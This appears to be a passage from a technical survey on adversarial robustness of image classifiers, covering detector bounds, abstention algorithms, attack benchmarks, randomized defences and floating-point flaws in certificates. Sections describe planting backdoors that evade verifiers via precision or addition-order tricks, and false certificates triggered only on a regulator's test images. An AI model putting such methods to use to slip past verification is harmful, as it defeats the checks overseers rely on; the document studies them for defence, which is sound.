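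Tramèr states this theorem for every metric, but the proof requires a midpoint between the original and perturbed inputs. For Hamming distance and r = 1, no other string lies within 1/2 of the input, so the detector never rejects. A classifier that is accurate without an attack but fooled by any single flip would be a counterexample.

A classifier with certificates can carry out this construction efficiently by rejecting every input it cannot certify at radius r/2. For example, the rRCM network had a certified accuracy of 51.2% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1.0. If it rejected every input it could not certify at that radius, it would be robust with rejection on the same 51.2% of images at distances up to almost 2.0 (apart from the small chance of a false certificate). But it would reject or mislabel the other 48.8% even without any perturbation.

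### Why the search may be infeasible

The construction in Theorem 4 is explicit, but its second step can take far too long. For a black-and-white picture of 784 pixels and a search radius of 15 flips, there are more than 10³¹ candidates. The detector may accept only the original picture, in which case the search amounts to undoing an unknown perturbation. For a neural network, this is a non-convex optimisation problem, so a method that improves its candidate step by step may get stuck before it reaches an accepted point.

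The theorem also requires the detector to resist every perturbation within the budget, including those that no efficient attacker could find. A classifier that rejects inputs that lack a valid signature does not meet this requirement, because an exhaustive search could find a forged signature.

Limits on what any classifier can achieve also apply to detectors at twice the distance, because a detector that exceeded such a limit could be turned into a classifier that exceeded it too. (Tramèr's text gives half the distance, which doesn't follow from Theorem 4.) Limits that rely on computational hardness don't carry over, because the classifier built from the detector would be inefficient. An efficient algorithm may therefore learn a robust detector even when no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier.

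### What the reduction implies for published detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check the claims of 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only flagging rates, he added the rates of false alarms and missed attacks to the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the failure rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% at a Euclidean budget of 4.0, giving a limit of 44%. If they held against every attack, the detector would be robust on at least 56% of images. By Theorem 4, there would then be an inefficient classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a budget of 2.0, where the best known classifier achieved 10%.

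The table shows six of the comparisons. The claimed accuracy counts rejected attacks as successes for the detector.

| Images | Metric | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection (at least) | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
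| ImageNet | Maximum norm | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Maximum norm | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a better classifier than any known at the time. Tramèr describes the implied improvement as large in all 12 cases, but 7% against 5% is a narrow margin. Another claim, for MNIST, used a Euclidean budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace many of the images with genuine ones from another class.

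The classifier implied by the reduction is inefficient, and unlimited computation might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but he argues that robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computation, and the reduction needs no additional training data. His evidence is that adversarially trained networks already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but fail on new ones. This argument is weaker for large budgets, where the networks trained by Dai and colleagues remained far above the lowest possible loss. The reduction is therefore a reason to distrust a claim about a detector, but it does not refute the claim. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

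Certified defences can be compared without choosing an attack. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had an accuracy of 39% at 4/255 in the maximum norm and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. In these two cases, allowing rejection roughly doubled the budget at a given accuracy, as the theorems suggest.

### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Many attackers make large changes to their inputs. A spammer, for example, may cover half of a forbidden image with a coloured rectangle. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary submit any inputs. The classifier may abstain, and it sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to abstain on.

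A simple example shows why it needs both. Suppose the label is 1 inside some unknown interval of the number line and 0 outside, and all 1,000 training examples have label 0. The interval must lie in one of the gaps between training examples, but the learner cannot know which one. If the learner abstains in every gap, it abstains on nearly every new input. If it always answers 0, an adversary who knows the interval can fill the batch with inputs from it.

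With a batch of 1,000 test inputs, the learner can abstain on all inputs in any gap that contains more than 50 of them and answer 0 on the rest. All inputs with label 1 lie in the same gap, so at most 50 answers are wrong. The learner rarely abstains on natural inputs, because more than 50 of them are unlikely to fall into a gap that contains none of the 1,000 training examples.

The algorithm Rejectron extends this idea to any class of rules. It first chooses a rule h that fits the training data. It then looks for another rule that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on unrejected test inputs that make up more than a share ε of the whole batch. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two rules disagree and searches again. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h's errors on the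 remaining test inputs make up at most a share ε of the whole batch. If they made up more, the search would not have ended, because the true rule also agrees with h on the training data and would meet the search condition.

Theorem 5.3 covers the following game. Nature draws n labelled training examples and n natural test inputs from the same distribution. The adversary knows all of them, the true rule and the algorithm, and it may replace any number of the test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then gives wrong answers on at most a share ε* of the altered batch, and it would reject at most a share ε* of the original batch, where

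ε* = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and it equals 10 for linear classifiers with nine features. For these classifiers, with δ = 0.01, ε* is 17% for 10,000 examples, 5.9% for 100,000 and 2.0% for a million. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, reaching an ε* of 10% would take about seven billion training examples and as many test inputs.

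The theorem caps refusals on the altered batch at ε* plus the share of inputs the adversary replaced. If the adversary replaces 30% of the inputs, the learner may reject up to 30% plus ε*. If it replaces all of them, the learner may reject every input. When the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, the bound uses the total variation distance between the two distributions in place of the replaced share. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a learner should sometimes reject most of what it receives.

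The limit on errors is also weak when few inputs are altered, because it is a share of the whole batch. With a million inputs and ε* = 2%, up to 20,000 answers may be wrong, so an adversary that alters only 1,000 inputs could fool the classifier on every one of them without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee is therefore mainly useful when an adversary alters many inputs.

For some classes of rules, no algorithm can reduce the sum of errors and refusals below a constant times √(d/n). Reducing that sum from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 100 times as many examples, versus about ten times as many in ordinary learning. *Beyond Perturbations* also proves that the number of test inputs must grow in the same way. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits *Beyond Perturbations* with the first abstention guarantees for every class of bounded VC dimension.

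These results assume that the true rule belongs to the class and does not change between training and use. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, the guarantee cannot in general be better than about √η, so when η is 1%, around 10% of answers may be wrong or refused. The algorithm is efficient only if there is an efficient way to find the best-fitting rule in the class.

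### Defences against attackers of bounded size

Gluch and colleagues also allow arbitrary inputs, but they limit the computing power of both sides. In the version of October 2026, the defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps the random choices behind the rule secret. The attacker studies both and submits a batch. The defender then labels and flags each input separately. An adversarial defence must satisfy two conditions:

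- Correctness: with high probability, the model has a low error rate on natural inputs.
- For every attacker up to a given circuit size, at least one of two properties holds. Robustness means that the model labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly. Distinguishability means that the rule flags the attacker's inputs and natural inputs at clearly different rates.

This works well for learning a threshold on uniformly distributed numbers. The rule flags any number for which both labels are consistent with the training examples. If the model mislabels a number, the true threshold and the model's threshold both fit the examples but disagree on that number, so the rule flags it. This holds against attackers of any size. If the learner's error is at most 1% with probability 99%, the rule flags at most 3% of natural inputs on average.

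The definition doesn't limit false alarms. A rule that flags 95% of attacked inputs and 90% of natural ones has an advantage of 0.05, so it satisfies distinguishability at that level even if the model labels every attacked input wrongly. Goldwasser and Kalai's guarantee requires both few errors and few refusals of natural inputs, while this one requires only one of the two properties for each attacker.

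Under cryptographic assumptions, detection can also be infeasible. Gluch and colleagues take any two-class task and attach an encryption of 0 to every natural input. The true label is the original label, flipped if the attached ciphertext decrypts to 1, so natural labels do not change. An attacker replaces the ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit. Since this flips half of the labels unpredictably, an efficient defender without the secret key can only guess, and has negligible advantage as a detector. The proof needs only secure public-key encryption, whereas an earlier attack of this kind relied on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Testing whole models has a similar limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a model may not be robust even if efficient testers cannot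 tell it from a robust one.

One theorem states that every classification task learnable by small enough circuits has either a widely effective attack or a defence, and it needs no cryptographic assumption. Its proof treats attackers and defenders of size somewhat below √S as players in a zero-sum game. The defender's payoff combines the probability of a correct label with the detector's advantage. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from roughly √S small circuits, and one circuit of size about S can implement this mixture. The attacker's mixture is the attack if the value of the game is low, and the defender's mixture supplies the flagging rule if the value is high. The rule secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to flag an input when the mixture flags it or when the mixture's label differs from the published model's. The theorem guarantees the winning strategy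 for only about half of all input lengths.

An active defence may also compute after receiving the inputs. Its definition adds a completeness condition, which requires these later answers to have a low error rate on natural inputs too. Gluch and colleagues prove that this extra computation can determine whether a defence succeeds on a generative task, where an input can have many valid answers. In their task, each input is a proof that someone has carried out a certain number of steps of a long computation, and a valid answer to an input with ℓ steps must be a proof of at least ℓ + √ℓ steps.

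The attacker feeds the published model's answers back to it as new inputs. After about 2,000 rounds, the chain reaches a million steps. Once the chain exceeds the work that went into training, the model fails, and the attacker submits the input on which it failed, encrypted so that the defender cannot recognise it. An active defence continues the computation from the input it receives, using about the square root of its training budget. The proof assumes a special form of fully homomorphic encryption, computations that parallel processing cannot speed up, and short proofs that a party can update after each step.

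No such separation exists for classification. Each input has only one correct label, so if the published model and the active defence disagree, one of them is wrong. An ordinary defence can therefore run the active defence inside its flagging rule and flag the inputs on which the published model disagrees with it.

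## Attack experiments

Most published robustness figures come from experiments. A researcher takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled test inputs, runs an attack algorithm that alters each input within a budget, and measures robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising the term for accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the budget.

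### Sampling error and weak attacks

Suppose a classifier for two equally likely classes labels 700 of 1,000 attacked images correctly. Its estimated advantage under this attack is 0.20. The standard error of the accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 73%. With 100 images, the interval would run from 61% to 79%, and with 10,000, from 69% to 71%.

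This interval describes only the attack that the researcher ran. Adversarial risk covers every allowed adversary, so the experiment shows only that the risk is between about 27% and 100%. Adding images narrows the interval but doesn't strengthen the attack. An attack experiment can refute a claim of robustness if the attack succeeds, but it can't prove the claim if the attack fails.

Testing with a weak attack can overstate a classifier's robustness by far more than the sampling error. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network, trained with a 2026 method, that is 86.36% accurate without an attack. Its robust accuracy is 60.44% under the weakest attack and 48.10% under the strongest, a difference of about 12 points. The sampling error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is only about 1 point.

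Researchers combine attacks and count an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. If one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on images 21 to 45, the separate robust accuracies are 70% and 75%, but the combined robust accuracy is 55%. Adding an attack can lower the combined figure but cannot raise it.

### The EV-CSA game

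Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, describe such experiments as a cryptographic game. They call it EV-CSA, for evasion under chosen-sample attacks. The adversary has access to two oracles, which answer its queries without revealing how they compute the answers:

1. The adversary receives the budget, a number N, a set of natural inputs with their labels, and as much information about the classifier as the threat model allows.
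2. It may send any input to the Classify oracle, which returns the classifier's label.
3. It submits its attempts to the Attack oracle. An attempt consists of a natural input x, an altered input x′ and a target label. The oracle accepts one attempt for each natural input and records a success if x′ is within the budget and the classifier gives it the target label.
4. After N attempts, the game outputs the success rate, which is the number of successes divided by N.

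The rule of one attempt per natural input stops the adversary from getting credit for many trivial variants of the same image. However, the adversary chooses which N inputs to attack. If it can fool the classifier on only 100 of 10,000 images, its success rate is 1 when N is 100 and 0.01 when N is 10,000. The success rate estimates the error rate under attack only if the adversary must attack every input or a random sample.

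In the untargeted version, an attempt succeeds if the classifier's labels for x and x′ differ (the prediction-change condition). A classifier that uses fresh randomness in every run can meet this condition even when x′ = x. If a two-class classifier gives the more likely label 90% of the time, two runs on the same image disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so an adversary that changes nothing would succeed 18% of the time. Comparing the output with the true label avoids this problem.

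The attacker's information in step 1 determines the level of attack. A blackbox attacker has only public information about the classifier, a graybox attacker knows part of its internals, and a whitebox attacker knows everything, including any defence. In the experiments of Sharad and colleagues, graybox means the attacker knows the neural network but does not know about the defence in front of it.

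In attack experiments, a defence counts as effective against an attack if it greatly reduces that attack's success rate or forces the attacker to use a much larger budget for the same success rate. This definition covers only one attack, whereas strong robustness requires a minimum advantage against every allowed adversary.

### Three randomized defences

Sharad and colleagues tested three defences that randomly alter the input before a neural network classifies it:

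- Cropping-Rescaling cuts 30 random sections out of the image, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions. The network also trains on cropped images.
- Region-Based Classification takes a majority vote over 10,000 random points in a small cube around the image. This resembles randomized smoothing with uniform noise, but comes without a certificate.
- Randomized Squeezing, their own proposal, adds uniform random noise to each pixel and then simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

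The graybox tests compared Randomized Squeezing with the same simplification without noise. They used up to 11 attacks per data set, with 100 altered images for each attack. The table gives the average percent accuracy across the attacks for two kinds of simplification per data set.

| Images | Simplification | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, with noise | Natural, no noise | Natural, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
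| MNIST | 1 bit per pixel | 62.7 | 61.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| MNIST | Median, 3 × 3 pixels | 55.3 | 56.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits per colour | 20.6 | 49.2 | 94.6 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median, 2 × 2 pixels | 77.3 | 78.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet | 5 bits per colour | 30.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet | Median, 2 × 2 pixels | 68.1 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 57.0 |

Without a defence, accuracy under attack was 13.0% on MNIST, 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet. The attacks started from images that the network labelled correctly, so accuracy on the attacked images can exceed accuracy on natural images. Noise helped a lot where the simplification alone was weak, but little or not at all where it was strong. On ImageNet, noise alone reached 67.8%, so it probably accounts for most of the gain in the fifth row.

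Each run was repeated 200 times, which averages out the classifier's randomness but adds no new images. With only 100 images per attack, the one- or two-point changes in the table could be due to chance.

ImageNet was the only dataset on which all three defences (Cropping-Rescaling, Region-Based Classification and Randomized Squeezing) were compared, and their ranking depended on the attack. Against the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, accuracy was 45–65% for Cropping-Rescaling, 34.7% for Region-Based Classification and 53.4% for Randomized Squeezing. Against an attack that minimises Euclidean distance, the figures were 40–65%, 79% and 70%, respectively. The ranges for Cropping-Rescaling come from the paper that proposed it.

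Sharad and colleagues ran whitebox attacks on 100 random ImageNet images, each with a random target class. The attacks took each defence into account and defeated all three. With enough steps, the network's average probability for the target class approached 1 under every defence. Randomness only slowed the attacks, which reached a target probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps without it. With it, reaching 0.6 took 20 to 50 steps against Cropping-Rescaling, 35 or 100 against Region-Based Classification and 45 or 140 against Randomized Squeezing, depending on the crop size or the amount of noise.

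The attacks also needed larger perturbations. On a normalised Euclidean scale, high-confidence attacks needed perturbations of less than 0.02 without randomness, and more than 0.035 against the two noise-based defences at their higher noise level. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough protection when an attacker has little time or limited resources. A cryptographer would consider a defence broken if it only multiplied the attacker's work by about seven, since an attacker can easily do the extra work.

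### Re-evaluating published defences

Many defences seemed strong because they disrupted the attack's search, an effect called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few colour levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. An attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, then finds no direction to follow, although a harmful perturbation may be close by.

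*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the threat models set in the defences' own papers. Cropping-Rescaling was one of the nine defences, so its 40–65% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence is not evidence of its accuracy against informed ones.

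Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences' developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen as instructive examples, so the count is not an estimate of how many published defences fail.

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds, and checking that each has run long enough to converge. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, automates part of this advice. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one that only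 queries the classifier, so it doesn't depend on gradients.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *RobustBench*, which introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, reports that almost all of the accuracies measured under the attack were lower than those originally published.

In late 2020, RobustBench listed 45 defended CIFAR-10 models for a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. The best had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, as reported in its own paper. AutoAttack gave 65.88%, so the original test had been just as strong. At the other end of the list, four published defences had robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, although their accuracy without an attack was between 89% and 94%. An undefended network also scored 0.00%. All four defences did worse than random guessing, which is right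 10% of the time on ten classes under any attack.

One weakness of a fixed set of attacks is that a developer can tune a defence until those particular attacks fail. *RobustBench* therefore restricts which models are eligible (it excludes randomized classifiers, for example) and invites outside researchers to submit stronger adaptive attacks. According to its website, adaptive tests take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

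### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each data set and budget. The last column subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/10, 1/100 or 1/1,000.

| Images | Metric and budget | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model | Robust accuracy | Advantage under attack |
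|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 93.6% | 99.50% | 75.28% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.51% | 99.50% | 87.28% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 75.13% | 96.08% | 44.78% | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | Maximum norm, 4/255 | 78.80% | 91.00% | 62.12% | 0.62 |

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. No model on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm had risen by about 9 points since late 2020, and the lower bounds computed from training images allow further improvement.

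Making these models robust lowers their ordinary accuracy. Comparing them with the best ordinary model overstates the loss, because that model may have a better architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean budget, 7.6 with the maximum norm, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the same one.

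The robust accuracies also depend on AutoAttack. Under 50-step PGD, *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% for the CIFAR-10 leader, about 3 points more than under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images and got results about half a point above the leaderboard's. It also names different CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaders, probably because it used a different version of the leaderboard. Rankings can also change as the perturbation budget grows, which *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies.

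These data sets have ten classes, so the baseline subtracted to compute the advantage is 1/10 instead of the 1/2 used for two classes. Subtracting 1/2 would give a classifier that guesses at random an advantage of −0.40. With the 1/10 baseline, random guessing scores zero, and the top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier under maximum-norm perturbations scores 0.65 out of a possible 0.90.

With ten classes, reversing the answers of a classifier that is always wrong no longer makes it perfect, because each wrong answer leaves nine candidates. The lowest possible advantage is −0.10. The adversary's advantage over a coin is also no longer the negative of the classifier's advantage. The CIFAR-10 leader has an error rate of 24.72% under attack, so the adversary's advantage is −0.25 instead of −0.65. To restore the symmetry, the adversary's baseline would have to be the 90% error rate of random guessing.

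### What the attacker knows

AutoAttack usually has full access to the model, but a real attacker may have much less. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) propose a game in which oracles give the attacker information about the model, the training data, the training method and the defence. One oracle dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second oracle's answers from the first's. For example, access to the model's parameters dominates access to its predicted labels, because anyone with the parameters can run the model.

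They then collected published results for undefended ImageNet models. An attack that could only query the model for labels caused an error rate of 99.5%, while attacks with access to the parameters caused error rates between 95.6% and 100%. Four other attacks had no access to the model and instead used its training data and training method. Three of these caused error rates of 72–93%, and the fourth caused an error rate of 19%.

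An attacker with the parameters can ignore them and use only the labels, so the best attack with parameters must do at least as well as the best attack with labels alone. These figures therefore don't show that labels are more useful than parameters. The published attacks used different metrics, budgets and target models, which hides the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* avoids much of this problem by running the same attacks on many models. It covers nine attacks and 181 models, with maximum-norm budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacker cannot inspect or query the target, so it prepares each perturbation on its own substitute model and then submits the result. The experiments test whether the attacker benefits from knowing if the target has a defence.

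The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended substitute is the one with median robustness.

| Images | Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

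On average, attackers do better when their substitute matches the target, though two of the weakest attacks are exceptions on ImageNet. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes, so they made defended targets look safer than they are. Under VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, defended CIFAR-10 models had an error rate of 15.7% when the attacker used an undefended substitute and 29.5% when the attacker used a defended one. The robustness of the defended substitute made no clear difference.

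Direct access to the target matters even more. Defended CIFAR-10 models had an average error rate of 25% when AutoAttack prepared its perturbations on a defended substitute. With full access, the average for the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison is 47% at the same budget. The two groups of models overlap but are not identical, so the difference of about 22 percentage points is only a rough measure of the effect of access. A robust accuracy is therefore incomplete without both the perturbation budget and a statement of what the attacker knew.

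The study also treats the choice of models as a game. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended model, the attacker chooses a substitute, and the attacker's payoff is the error rate under attack, including the mistakes the model would make anyway. These are the payoffs for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
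| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender reveals which kind of model it uses, its best choice is the defended one. The attacker then picks a defended substitute and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender keeps its choice secret and uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, the error rate is 36.07% with either substitute. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 points. Across the 18 combinations of attack and data set, disclosure raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 cases and made no difference in the other seven.

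These differences are small. For a single model with an error rate of 36%, the sampling error on the study's 5,000 ImageNet images is about 1.3 points. Averaging over many models and using the same images throughout makes the comparison more precise, but the smallest differences could still be due to chance.

The result also depends on what the defender discloses. In the study's transparent version of the game, the defender must commit to one kind of model and announce it. If it could instead announce that it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, without revealing which model handles a given input, the attacker would still get only 36.07%, so announcing the policy would not hurt the defender. Similarly, an encryption algorithm can be public as long as the key and the random choices stay secret.

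## Tests of certificates and threat models outside the proof

A correct proof about a classifier may not protect the system that uses it, for three reasons. The computer's arithmetic may differ from the arithmetic the proof assumes. The proof may cover the wrong set of perturbations, because some of them change the true label or because attackers make changes outside the set. Finally, the proof shows only that the predicted label stays constant, which may not be what the user needs.

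### Rounding errors at the edge of the radius

Certificates are theorems about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding can therefore make a computed radius slightly larger than the true one.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in this gap. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the distance from the input to the classifier's flat boundary. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ by at most two floating-point steps in each coordinate. It succeeds if one of these points gets a different label and is within the computed radius of the original input. For one handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925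 and the attack succeeded at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

Computing that distance also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two tests. The looser test uses the distance that ordinary software computes, and the stricter one uses an upper bound on the true distance. If the certificates held, every success rate below would be zero.

| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Success, looser test | Success, stricter test |
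|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Exact formula | up to 23% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, digits 0 and 1 | Bound propagation | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, all digits | Integer programming | 15.8% | not tested |

They also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but rounding probably explains little of this. The 21% comes from votes among only 100 noisy copies, and at the same noise level the rate falls below 5% with 10,000 copies. Since the attack tries 1,000 neighbouring points per image, some close votes will come out wrong by chance.

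Most attackers gain nothing from such tiny violations, because someone who can move an input by 333.6087764918924 can usually move it a little further. However, subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the errors can be large. Jin and colleagues used huge inputs and tiny weights to produce errors of about 1,000 in the radius of a linear classifier. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each intermediate result, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Reporting the lower limit as the radius reduced the attack success rate on random linear classifiers to zero in both tests. They left neural networks to future work.

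### False certificates from smoothing

Rounding can do much more damage to randomized smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example in which the input is a single number x. The base classifier outputs 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255. With real numbers the output is always 1, but on a computer the subtraction may lose the last digits of x, which can make the output 0.

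The equality holds practically every time when x is a noisy copy of a, but only 46% of the time when x is a noisy copy of 0, so the smoothed classifier labels a as 1 and the point 0 as 0. With a noise level of 0.5, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, even though the point 0 is only 0.82 away.

A smoothing certificate requires noisy copies of nearby inputs to be hard to tell apart, but rounding can make this easy. If an attacker changes half of the 3,072 values in a colour image by 2/255, the image moves by about 0.31. At a noise level of 1, the total variation distance between the two Gaussian distributions is then only 0.12. But by Voráček and Hein's estimate, for a suitable choice of changes, a noisy floating-point copy of the original has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible copy of the altered image, so a distinguisher that examines the last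 digits has an advantage of almost 1.

Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that memorises 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. Its certified accuracy is 100% at radius 3, yet each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest manufacturer could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network so that the false certificates appear only on images a regulator is known to use. They compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

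Their repair rounds every noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel levels. It samples the rounded values directly from their exact probabilities, which avoids adding noise in floating point. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, and the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. In the one-number example, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which no longer reaches the point 0.

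The repair adds almost no time if all images share one set of noise samples. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With shared samples, however, certificates for different images may fail together. For an ordinary trained network, certified accuracy on 500 images changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so false certificates of this kind are mainly a concern when the developer has a reason to cheat.

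### The verified network and the deployed one

Even when a verifier handles its own rounding correctly, its proof applies to the network defined with real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that the deployed network is a different function. Its outputs depend on the precision of the numbers and the order of additions, which vary with hardware, software and the number of inputs processed together.

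Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, the result is 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic in the original order gives exactly 512 and misses the 0. The repair by Jin and colleagues therefore solves this problem only if the verifier and the deployed network add in the same order.

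Szász and colleagues used such neurons to trigger a backdoor in an MNIST network. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in its normal state and 0.11% once the backdoor was triggered. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on four kinds of backdoored network.

| Trigger | Configurations that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Precision different from the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
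| Order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest (the 512 ones) | 0 of 10 |

The hardest trigger never fired in the eight environments tested, so it remains a theoretical threat. The precision trigger is more practical, since running the network with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers sets it off. Both triggers require someone to tamper with the network before verification.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a complete repair. They say that bound propagation would be valid for a deterministic deployment if the verifier reproduced the deployment's exact order of operations, precision and rounding, but each certificate would then apply to only one hardware and software configuration. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as an alternative.

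### Perturbations that change the true label

Even with exact arithmetic, a certificate can cover too many perturbations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied invariance adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in a way that changes their true label but not the classifier's output.

To change which digit people see in an MNIST image, an algorithm slightly shifts and rotates training images of other digits, finds the one closest to the test image, and uses it to alter the test image within the perturbation budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the images, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit.

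| Budget (maximum norm) | Method | Images whose human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

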